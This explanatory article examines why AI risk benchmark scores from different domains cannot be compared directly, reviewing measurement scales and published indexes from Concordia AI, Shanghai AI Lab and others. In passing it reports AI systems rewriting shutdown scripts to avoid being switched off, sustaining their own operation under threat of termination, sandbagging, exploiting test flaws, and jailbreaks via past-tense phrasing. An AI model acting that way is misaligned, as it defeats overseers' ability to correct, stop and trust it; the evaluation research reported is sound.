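# Comparing AI Risk Scores Across Cyber, Biological and Other Domains

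## What a benchmark score measures and when two scores can be compared

AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups test AI models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, and for weak points in the safeguards against such use. They run separate tests for each kind of harm. A cyberattack test might have a model try to break into a simulated company network, while a biology test might include questions about growing and handling viruses. Tests for loss of control, in which an AI system acts without anyone being able to correct or stop it, might check whether a model can get past a monitor. Most tests produce a score, often a percentage, and publishers of safety assessments and public rankings print the scores side by side or combine them into one index. Readers want to know which danger is largest and which model is worst. Whether they can tell from the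 scores depends on what each score measures and how, if at all, the scales are connected.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that testers give to different AI models under stated conditions. A *risk domain* is a type of possible harm with its own tests, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A *capability score* measures how well a model performs tasks that seem relevant to a harm, for instance by the share of hacking exercises it completes. A *safeguard score* measures how reliably a model, or the system around it, refuses or blocks harmful use. A *risk score* is a number that its publisher computes from capability scores, safeguard scores or both, and presents as a measure of risk.

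Researchers built most benchmarks to compare methods, and a benchmark used to decide whether a model is safe to release has to meet a higher standard. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks with such decisions in mind. They listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead a decision-maker, and judged that all 26 carried a significant risk of doing so on at least one of five dimensions, such as correctness or coverage. These judgments rest on expert guesses about how severe and how likely each failure is. When five of the researchers scored the same benchmark separately, their agreement was moderate (0.53 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

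### What a benchmark leaves out of risk

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A capability score covers a small part of that. If a model completes 70% of a set of hacking exercises, the score measures how well it does when someone gives it those exercises and a particular set of tools. It doesn't measure how many people would try the same thing against a real target, how often they would try, what defences they would meet or how much damage a success would do. Safeguard scores leave out the same factors.

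Factors that a benchmark score leaves out, such as how common each kind of request is, can matter far more than what it measures. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) give an example in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, using the results of Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, on a benchmark of harmful requests. The model's refusal rates were similar, at 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence and extremism. The researchers then multiplied each failure rate by the share of such requests in WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries to chatbots. That share was 5.93% for sexual content and 0.79% for violence and extremism. The estimated share of all queries that end in a harmful answer was therefore about 1.15% for sexual content and 0.12% for violence and extremism, nearly a tenfold gap.

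That is still a frequency, not a risk. The paper notes that a frequent but mild harm may matter less than a rare catastrophic one, so violence and extremism could still be the worse category once severity is included. The method also suits common harms best, because a sample of ordinary conversations contains almost no information on how many people want to build a biological weapon.

Models with the same benchmark score can also differ in potential harm because one has more users. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the threshold for a good answer in 12.5% of cases about suicide attempts with injury. They estimated that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as great, mainly because they assumed that 59% of the teenagers concerned used OpenAI's service and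 3% used Anthropic's.

A worked example on copyright in the same paper shows how many outside numbers are needed to turn a benchmark score into a loss in dollars. The benchmark supplied one factor, the 0.6% rate at which attempts to extract protected text from GPT-4 Turbo succeeded. The other four were the share of queries that make such attempts (about 1%), the share of infringements that end in a lawsuit (about 0.2%), the number of queries a year on a medium-sized platform (about 3.65 million) and a typical damages award (about \$31,600). Multiplying the five gives a loss on the order of \$10,000 a year. The paper presents this calculation as an illustration of the structure of such an estimate. Awards two standard deviations above the typical one run to \$2.9 million, so uncertainty about severity alone could change the estimate a hundredfold, while a modest improvement in the benchmark's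 precision would hardly change it.

### Three different comparisons

People who set risk scores side by side may be making any of three comparisons, and each rests on its own assumptions.

Comparing two models on one test is the easiest to defend. It assumes that both models faced the same tasks under the same conditions, and that the gap between them is larger than chance would produce. For a test of $n$ questions on which the models score $s_1$ and $s_2$ (as fractions), the standard error of the gap is roughly

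$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n} + \frac{s_2(1-s_2)}{n}}$$

and the usual convention treats a gap as real when it exceeds 1.96 times that figure. Take scores of 60% and 70%. On a test with 40 tasks, the gap would have to exceed about 21 points, so the ten points between the models could easily be luck. On a test with 1,000 tasks it would have to exceed only about 4. (The formula treats the two models' errors as independent. Models that tend to fail the same questions need a smaller gap.) Many tests of dangerous abilities use long, expensive tasks and therefore have few of them, which makes this more than a technicality.

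Scores from two different tests in one domain can't be compared directly, because the tests may differ in difficulty. If a model scores 70% on one hacking test and 40% on another, the second test is probably harder. To put both scores on one scale, an analyst has to assume that the tests measure the same ability, and needs either models that took both tests or questions that appear in both. Testing specialists call this linking. The assumption of a single ability can fail. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, which outlines how the general theory of measurement might apply to AI, Perrier (2025) points out that one system may beat another on some tasks and lose on others, in which case there may be no single ranking from less to more capable.

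Comparing a 60% score in cyberattack with a 50% score in biology assumes that both scores measure the same quantity. If that quantity is harm, the comparison requires an estimate of how test performance translates into harm in each domain. That estimate must account for how often people would attempt to cause harm, what obstacles they would face and how severe the harm would be, which the tests leave out. Giving the same models both tests can show which test they find harder, but not how much damage would follow if they succeeded at the tasks.

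### Scale types and the rescaling rule

Which comparisons between numbers are meaningful depends on the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens published the standard classification in 1946, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains it with examples from physics. On an *ordinal scale*, only the order of the values has meaning. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. On an *interval scale*, such as degrees Celsius, differences also have meaning, but the zero point is arbitrary. A *ratio scale*, such as kilograms, metres or kelvins, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

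Each type of scale is defined by the changes one can make to its numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves order. An interval scale allows multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale allows only multiplying by a positive number, as in converting inches to centimetres.

A statement about scores therefore has meaning only if it stays true, or stays false, under every permitted rescaling. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives Stevens's version of this rule, which is that statisticians should use only statistics that do not change between equally legitimate ways of assigning the numbers. For example, the claim that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as one at 30 depends on the choice of scale, because the ratio of the same two temperatures is about 1.6 in Fahrenheit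 (140 to 86) and about 1.1 in kelvins. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement and Measurement Theory* remarks that science has little use for such statements.

Perrier sorts AI measurements by the same scheme. Leaderboard positions are ordinal, since they show that model A is ahead of model B but not by how much. Training time and energy use are on ratio scales. An ability score estimated from a model's pattern of right and wrong answers could be on an interval scale, which falls between the two, though Perrier calls this example hypothetical.

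A score's scale type can depend partly on convention. *Basic Measurement Theory* considers records of how often each item in a set beats each other item. It derives two equally valid sets of numbers from the same records, one whose ratios carry the information and one whose differences do. A claim that one model is "twice as able" as another on such a scale may therefore reflect a choice of notation.

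A hypothetical example shows how the rule affects comparisons between domains. Three models, A, B and C, take a cyberattack test and a biology test of 100 questions. The makers of the biology test then add 100 easier questions, which all three models answer correctly.

| Model | Cyberattack test | Biology test, original | Biology test, easier questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | 62.5% |
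| B | 55% | 36% | 68% |
| C | 65% | 49% | 74.5% |

On the original figures, every model looks more dangerous in cyberattack than in biology. Switching to the longer biology test reverses this for every model, though the models themselves haven't changed. Each new biology score is half the old one plus 50. This is the same kind of change as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it is allowed even on an interval scale. The order of the models within biology stays the same, with C ahead of B and B ahead of A in both versions.

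Even if both tests had a true zero, a reader could not tell whether a model's biology score was higher than its cyberattack score. A scale with a true zero, called a ratio scale, still allows a change of unit, and doubling the original biology scores would also put all three models' biology scores above their cyberattack scores. Asking which is higher is like asking whether five kilograms is more than three metres. If both tests did have ratio scales, a reader could compare growth rates without a common unit. From A to C, the original biology score nearly doubles, while the cyberattack score rises by about 60%.

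A score of 49% means 49 correct answers out of every 100 questions, and unlike a temperature, it cannot be rescaled. Stevens called the scale for such counts and probabilities absolute. But readers of a risk table care about the ability or danger that the questions stand for. A pass rate is at best an ordinal measure of danger, because it depends on how many easy questions the test's makers wrote.

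Some statisticians reject Stevens's scheme as a guide to practice. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that its modern users have never dealt with the classical criticisms and ignore decades of progress in data analysis. They object to using scale types to dictate which statistical methods an analyst may apply, and an average of ordinal scores can indeed be a useful summary or predict something else well. But the reversal in the table does not depend on banning any method. Anyone who claims that biology is the greater danger still has to explain why one set of questions, rather than the other, gives the right scale.

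A scale does more than rank results when its makers tie it to something outside the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives the example of temperature, where the freezing and boiling of water serve as reference points for defining differences or ratios. There are early attempts to do this for AI. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) rates the difficulty of sequence puzzles by how hard each is for a reference model to encode, and proposes a test of whether the result is a ratio scale. If it is, swapping the reference model should multiply all abilities by the same constant, as when converting kelvins to degrees Rankine. The paper presents the ratio scale as a possibility to be tested empirically, not as a finding. It also concerns only puzzle-solving, and no comparable reference points exist for danger.

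### Validity, saturation and test conditions

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers or users take it to measure. A multiple-choice virology test may measure textbook recall when the concern is laboratory skill. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. Comparing scores between domains is harder still, because the two tests may differ in construct validity. If hacking exercises resemble real intrusions more closely than quiz questions resemble weapons work, equal scores on the two tests represent unequal abilities.

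A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the top, so that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and compared the gap between the best and fifth-best model on each with the expected noise. They rated saturation high or very high on 29 of them, meaning a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Because their index measures only the gap relative to the noise, it is also high when the leading models cluster at a low score, which they call stagnation rather than saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but with only four private benchmarks that is weak evidence. The count of 29 is also uncertain because it depends on how test size is treated. To stop a few huge tests from dominating,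 they treated a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which inflates the noise. When they used the full numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of their five saturation bands, though the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. On a saturated test of a dangerous ability, a much more able model can score the same as its predecessor, so a flat line on a chart of such scores is no evidence that the danger has levelled off.

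Test conditions affect a score as much as the questions do. Testers choose the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts, the computing power a model may use on each answer, and the harness, meaning the software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated tries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts under a mandate from governments, notes that a model's effective abilities can keep improving after its developers finish it, because users can give it more computing power. It also notes that results depend heavily on the prompt and the particular test examples, so a low score is weak evidence that a model cannot do something dangerous. Two laboratories that report 40% and 60% for the same model on the same questions may both be right, because their test conditions may differ. If a laboratory spends months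 on its cyberattack harness and an afternoon on its biology prompts, the difference between its scores in the two domains will partly reflect that unequal effort.

### What reviews of safety benchmarks have found

In a January 2026 review, Yu and colleagues examined how far existing benchmarks meet these requirements. They coded 210 AI safety benchmarks by which risks each covers, how it handles the probability and severity of harm, and whether its scores connect to anything measurable in the world. On coverage, they classed 170 (81%) as tests of risks that were already well understood, with triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 searched for new forms of known problems, and only seven dealt with risks that the field overlooks or had not foreseen.

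On probability, 166 benchmarks (79%) used the share of passes and failures as their main or only result. Some of their makers call this share the probability of unsafe behaviour. The reviewers object that it is a frequency on one chosen set of prompts, usually without an error margin, whereas a safety engineer's probability accounts for the conditions of use and how failures depend on each other. On severity, only 36 benchmarks distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their grades, such as earlier research or an industry standard. About fourteen in fifteen benchmarks therefore lack a reasoned basis for calling one failure worse than another, which a comparison between domains needs.

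Only 79 of the reviewed benchmarks (38%) tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Benchmark documentation rarely states whether a difference in score corresponds to a proportional difference in risk. In the reviewers' example, a drop in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm. 143 benchmarks (68%) tested single exchanges, although much real use runs over many turns.

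The authors coded the tests by hand and describe their counts as indicative. They also defined AI safety broadly, so the 210 tests include many for social bias and offensive language, and the percentages may not hold for the smaller group of tests for cyberattack or weapons. However, so few tests have reasoned severity grades that moderate coding errors would not change the overall finding.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results from before a model's release do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk afterwards. One reason is that many benchmarks miss the ability they claim to assess. For instance, a model can use a shortcut to find the right option in a multiple-choice question. A model can also score well and still behave badly in use. In one study they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage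 points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. Testers also cannot foresee every way of misusing a model. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has gotten around some safeguards.

These errors can make a score too high, if the model saw the test questions in its training data, or too low, if testers prompt it badly or it underperforms when tested. Experimenters have observed this underperformance and call it sandbagging. The balance of errors need not be the same for a hacking test and a biology test, so analysts have no standard correction to apply to both scores before comparing them.

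## Concordia AI's Risk Index and Shanghai AI Lab's risk zones

Two organisations in China publish results for several risk domains side by side. Concordia AI, which does research and consulting on AI safety, runs a monitoring platform that gives each model a Risk Index score in each of four domains. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has sorted models into green, yellow and red zones in areas that range from cyberattack to persuasion. Both schemes use separate tests for each domain, and neither converts the results into a shared unit of harm, so neither ranks the dangers against each other, though a reader could easily assume that they do.

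### How the Risk Index works

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its first quarterly report, for the third quarter of 2025, tracked models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI argued that the platform was needed because developers assess their own models without a common standard, while outside testers usually publish one-off results that can't show a trend. The platform scores models on capability and safety. The Risk Index reflects both, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can have a low index.

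The scores for each domain come from different tests. The cyber offence tests include WMDP-Cyber (multiple-choice questions on attack knowledge), CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit (exploiting software flaws) and CyBench (exercises from hacking contests). For biology, BioLP-Bench tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols, and two parts of LAB-Bench cover cloning experiments and reading DNA and protein sequences. Two other biology tests, SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio, measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. Chemistry has a knowledge test (WMDP-Chem) and a refusal test (SOSBench-Chem).

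Loss of control is harder to test, and Concordia AI relies partly on MASK, an honesty benchmark. It treats honesty as a proxy and an early warning, since a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. This is reasonable, but a model that lies under pressure is very different from one that nobody can shut down. MASK is less directly linked to the harm than a hacking exercise, which resembles part of a real attack.

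### Did loss of control grow fastest?

In the first report's headline figures, the highest Risk Index reached by any model rose over one year by 50% in loss of control, 38% in biology, 31% in cyber offence and 17% in chemistry. These figures don't support the conclusion that loss of control is the fastest-growing danger.

A percentage rise in the Risk Index is meaningful only if a score of zero means no danger at all. Suppose, with invented starting points, that the loss-of-control record rose from 20 to 30 and the cyber record from 50 to 65.5, which are rises of 50% and 31%. Suppose also that 25 of the cyber points came from easy questions that every model answers. If Concordia AI stopped awarding those points, the cyber record would go from 25 to 40.5, a rise of 62%, and cyber would appear to be the faster-growing danger. Comparing rises in points instead of percentages doesn't help, because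 the honesty and hacking tests have different units.

The figures also track a running maximum, which can never fall. One unusual model can set a record, and testing more models makes a new record more likely even if the typical model hasn't changed. A record can therefore climb by half while several of the most widely used model families stay level. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four domains. The index rose sharply in loss of control for Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and in biology for Tencent's Hunyuan. The indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then declined in cyber offence, biology and chemistry.

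Chemistry's rise of 17% may be low because the WMDP-Chem test is saturated. Scores on it rose only slightly over the year and differed little between models, as one would expect from a saturated test. Knowledge of chemical weapons could also really have improved slowly. The 17% figure isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### The same problem inside one domain

The three cyber tests show that even a single domain has no obvious growth rate. The table gives the best score on each test at the start and end of the year and expresses the improvement in three ways.

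| Test | Earlier top score | Later top score | Gain in points | Gain in per cent | Share of the gap to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 68.9 | 88.0 | 19.1 | 28% | 61% |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | 55.4 | 91.7 | 36.3 | 66% | 81% |
| CyBench | 25.0 | 40.0 | 15.0 | 60% | 20% |

CyberSecEval2 scores improved the most by every measure. Of the other two benchmarks, scores on WMDP-Cyber, which tests attack knowledge, rose more in points, while contest hacking scores rose more in percentage terms. The percentage gain also depends on the baseline. WMDP-Cyber offers four answers to each question, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25 by guessing. Its top score rose by 28% measured from 0, but by 44% measured from 25.

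CyBench has only 40 exercises, so a rise from 25% to 40% means solving six more. With so few exercises, a 15-point gap between two models can arise by chance, so the apparent 60% growth could be partly luck.

Two of the tests were close to saturation, so an index built on them would soon change more slowly even if models kept improving at the same pace. Readers also can't rank the top scores of 88.0, 91.7 and 40.0 against each other, because the tests may differ in difficulty.

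Comparisons of safeguards across domains also depend on which tests are used. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful biology requests, but only 15% did on SOSBench-Bio. On SOSBench-Chem, 30% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful chemistry requests. Biology safeguards therefore look stronger than chemistry safeguards if biology is measured with SciKnowEval, and weaker if it is measured with SOSBench-Bio. Comparing the two SOSBench tests is fairer because they share a design, but it still assumes that the biology and chemistry requests are equally dangerous and equally easy to recognise as harmful.

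Some of the biology tests have human scores as an outside reference point. Four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, did better than human experts at troubleshooting protocols on BioLP-Bench, and two did better than experts on the cloning scenarios. On DNA and protein sequences, the best model, GPT-5, scored 71.5, while humans scored 79. Comparisons with humans are easier to interpret than an index value, and they remain true if someone rescales the test.

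### What the index can support

Comparisons within one domain are more reliable, provided that the tests, their weighting and the test conditions stay the same. The platform can show whether Qwen models have a higher biology index than Claude models, or whether the cyber record rose between two quarters. It can also compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with proprietary ones. In the first report, the two groups were about equally capable and safe across the broad field, though the most capable models were mostly proprietary. In biology, however, the open-weight models had notably lower scores.

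Later editions show why the condition about unchanged tests matters. According to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the report for the first quarter of 2026, published in May, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. That contrast needs no common scale because it compares only the direction of change in each domain. According to later headlines, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in July and announced in August that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

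A severalfold rise is much larger than the rises of 17% to 50% in the first report. Models became much more capable in those months, so a large part of the rise may be real. But a new version can also bring new tests or a new formula, and a rise that coincides with it is evidence of growing danger only to the extent that older models are also scored on the new version. Statistical agencies handle such breaks by running the old and new methods together for a period. Scoring the same models on both versions would let readers separate changes in the models from changes in the measure.

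### The Risk Pareto Frontier

An index that merges capability with safety needs a rule for weighing one against the other, and the choice of rule can change which model looks worse. The table shows three invented models under two rules. Both use the safety shortfall, which is 100 minus the safety score. The first rule multiplies the capability score by the shortfall as a percentage, and the second averages the capability score and the shortfall.

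| Model | Capability | Safety | Product rule | Average rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 80 | 16 | 50 |
| Q | 40 | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| R | 35 | 60 | 14 | 37.5 |

The riskiest model is Q under the product rule and P under the average rule. Choosing between the rules would require knowing how much harm a capable, well-guarded model does compared with a weaker one that refuses few requests.

Concordia AI also reports a comparison that avoids the choice, called the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. In the example, R is not on the frontier because Q is more capable and less safe. P and Q are both on it, and the method doesn't rank them against each other because P is more capable than Q but also safer.

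This uses only the order of the models on each score, so an ordinal scale is enough. It still requires some judgment, because the Capability Score combines several tests and their weights can change the order. A place on the frontier doesn't by itself mean that a model is dangerous. Ties aside, the frontier always includes the most capable model, even if its safeguards are excellent, and the least safe model, even if it can do almost nothing.

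The frontier is more useful for seeing which kinds of model extend it. In the first report, most models on it were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models and about the same on safety. This finding doesn't depend on how the two scores are weighted against each other. Like the index, though, each frontier covers only one domain, so comparing two frontiers doesn't show whether biology or cyber offence is worse.

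### How Shanghai AI Lab draws its lines

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) assigned models to three zones instead of scoring them on an index, and each zone calls for a particular response. Developers may deploy a green-zone model routinely while continuing to monitor it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red-zone model, developers should suspend development, deployment or both until they have reduced the risk.

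Two lines separate the zones. The red line is an outcome that the laboratory considers intolerable, and the yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to such an outcome. Each scenario combines the model's deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the ability that would make the harm possible. A biology scenario, for instance, might combine a freely downloadable model, a person who wants to cause an outbreak, and the ability to correct failed laboratory procedures.

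The yellow line comes from an earlier paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). The title refers to the principle that AI safety should keep pace with capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. The paper proposes only basic testing for models below the yellow line and more rigorous assurance for those above it. It also calls for scientific consensus on the nature of the risks and on where the boundaries should lie.

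The 2025 edition tested 18 models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in seven areas. No model crossed a red line.

| Area | Where the models fell in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
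| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion between AI systems | No zone |

Shanghai AI Lab doesn't assign collusion a zone because it classes collusion as a systemic risk, which can't be assessed from a single model's capability alone. In the collusion test, several AI agents worked together to defraud a target.

### Is yellow the same in every area?

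A yellow result requires the same response, stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, whether it concerns persuasion or self-replication. That may be enough for a developer deciding whether to release a model. The developer can act on the worst zone in any area without deciding whether manipulation is worse than a biological attack.

The evidence behind a yellow rating varies, however. Most models were rated yellow for persuasion because they shifted opinions effectively in tests. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it added that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling. A model rated yellow for persuasion, where tests showed an effect, could therefore pose a very different danger from one rated yellow for biology, where the laboratory was unsure.

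Each red line marks an unacceptable outcome, but some of these outcomes could harm far more people than others. The distance from yellow to red can also differ, so a yellow model may be close to catastrophe in one area and far from it in another. The colours rank risk within one area, but across areas a shared colour shows only that the laboratory thinks the same precautions are due. That is a policy judgment, and it is sound only if the laboratory drew every line with similar strictness.

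Because the three categories are broad, scores can also change without moving a risk into a different category. Shanghai AI Lab noted that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually declined in newly released models, yet cyber offence stayed green throughout. Readers need the underlying scores as well as the colour to see whether a risk is approaching the yellow line.

### The 2026 edition

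The project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists version 1.5 as the current edition and describes it as an incremental update. For that edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in five of the seven areas, leaving out the biology and chemistry area and the collusion area. Its main list has 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The overview table no longer has the first edition's column for risk zones. The conclusions describe current risks as manageable overall and give separate findings for each area.

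Those findings have no common unit, so they can't be ranked by danger. For cyber offence, the researchers report a weighted success rate. For persuasion, they report that a new training method reduced a model's shifts of opinion by up to 62%. For deception, they found that mixing as little as 1% to 5% of flawed examples into the training data was enough to make a model dishonest in unrelated subjects. For self-replication, they tested 21 model variants on keeping a service running under threat of termination, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the final goal in 70% of cases.

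The two editions don't form a time series. None of the 13 models in the new edition's main list were among the 18 in the first. The main cyber benchmark, PACEbench, grew to 32 test environments, 17 of them new, so any trend would have to be measured on the older ones alone. The two editions' results for uncontrolled AI research and development concern different dangers. The first edition looked for models that pretend to share their developers' goals, while the second concentrates on agents that pick up unsafe habits as they add to their own memory and tools.

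PACEbench shows how much a score depends on the realism of the test. Each model had five attempts at every exercise and needed to succeed only once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 59% of exercises with a single vulnerable machine. Its score fell to 37% on networks of several machines, most of which mixed vulnerable machines with secure ones, and to 13% when it had to break into one machine to reach the next. Liu and colleagues argue that tests in which every target is vulnerable can overstate a model's ability to attack real systems. All these scores date from January 2026 or earlier, and much stronger models have come out since.

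The overall PACEbench score weights the four types of exercise at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 0.335, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 0.280. The paper is inconsistent about the fourth type, three exercises behind a web firewall. The results table lists one success each for three models, but according to the text, no model succeeded at any. If the text is right, Claude's score drops to about 0.27, GPT-5.2's drops to about 0.21, and MiniMax-M2.1's falls by more than 40%, but the order of the ten models stays the same. The choice of weights affects the order more. With equal weights and the table's figures, MiniMax-M2.1 would move from seventh place to fourth.

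### One model in depth: DeepSeek V4 Pro

A report on a single model can make distinctions that an index or a colour leaves out. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) covers the four domains of the monitoring platform plus harmful manipulation. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The two agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the outcome.

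Concordia AI compared the model with its April predecessor and with three competitors (GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol). It concluded that the new model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best proprietary and the best open-weight models in all five domains. This conclusion rests on five separate comparisons, each between models within a single domain, so it doesn't require a common scale across domains.

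The assessment also identifies cyberattacks and biology as the main areas of concern for misuse, based on what the model can do. The model can help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it exceeds human baselines on selected benchmarks and may help with laboratory troubleshooting. In chemistry, it has substantial knowledge but doesn't match the strongest models tested. These descriptions let readers see the basis for the priorities and disagree with it, which is difficult with an index value alone.

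Every domain has results with and without guardrails, the additional protections around a model. When attackers adapted their methods to get past the model's refusals, its safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the domain. Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The attacks and the scoring may not be equally demanding in each domain, so this larger gain doesn't mean that guardrails prevent more harm in biology.

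With guardrails, the model was as safe as comparable open-weight models or safer. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the guardrails, so one model has at least two levels of risk. Concordia AI concludes that lower dangerous capability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk in deployment. A single Risk Index would have to represent one configuration or combine the two, and a combined score might not be accurate for either group of users.

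The loss-of-control results are also hard to interpret. Without guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, and with guardrails it did so in 12%. But the testers found from their logs that the model often recognised that it was being tested. It may have behaved better than it would in real use, or it may have treated the exercise as a game with no consequences. The testers also saw some tendency to search for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment, which could raise capability scores. They advise caution in interpreting the shutdown results. Comparing the 40% with a biology quiz score calls for the same caution, because recognising the test matters much less in a quiz.

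## Safety indexes and dashboards that combine many hazards

A company choosing a chatbot may want one overall safety score, since it rarely has time to read a long assessment of each candidate. Three public projects report their results differently. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, combines five evaluations into a single safety score. EuroSafeAI, a research group, runs a dashboard that lets readers choose how to combine the scores. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes separate results for each hazard.

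Most of the scores in these projects measure how models behave rather than what they can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its specific capabilities. According to Anthropic, calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it "scored better on a set of evals someone built". An overall index adds another human choice, which is how to combine those evaluations.

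### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Four of its five parts are the firm's versions of public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench). The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the firm's own test of whether models still refuse when users try to get around their refusals.

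Artificial Analysis gives models both harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm, because a score based only on refusals would rank a model that refused everything first. It combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. Refusals of harmful requests get more weight because the harms are severe.

The weights in a combined index can decide which model ranks first. The original *FORTRESS*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, scores potential risk and needless refusals separately, and lower is better on both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for needless refusals, while OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 and 5.2. If an analyst subtracts each figure from 100 and averages them with equal weights, o1 leads by 86.6 to 82.1. If risk counts for 80%, Claude leads by 84.4 to 81.6. The order changes when the weight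 on risk passes about 69%. Both models are old, but the same choice arises whenever one model is stricter and the other more helpful.

The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, including offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This removes most disagreement about the right answer to each request. But any merged score still implies how many extra refusals of hacking requests would make up for one helpful answer about a nerve agent, and limiting the index to these harms doesn't settle what that number should be.

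Test conditions also differ between types of model. The firm tests proprietary models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers). This imitates what someone determined to misuse each model could do. But a proprietary model's lead may then come partly from the filters around it, so the comparison is less useful to a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters.

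### The dashboard for the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers meet their legal duties under the EU AI Act, lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks into these categories and tested 18 models on them. The resulting Systemic Risk Index gives safer models higher scores, whereas Concordia AI's Risk Index gives them lower ones.

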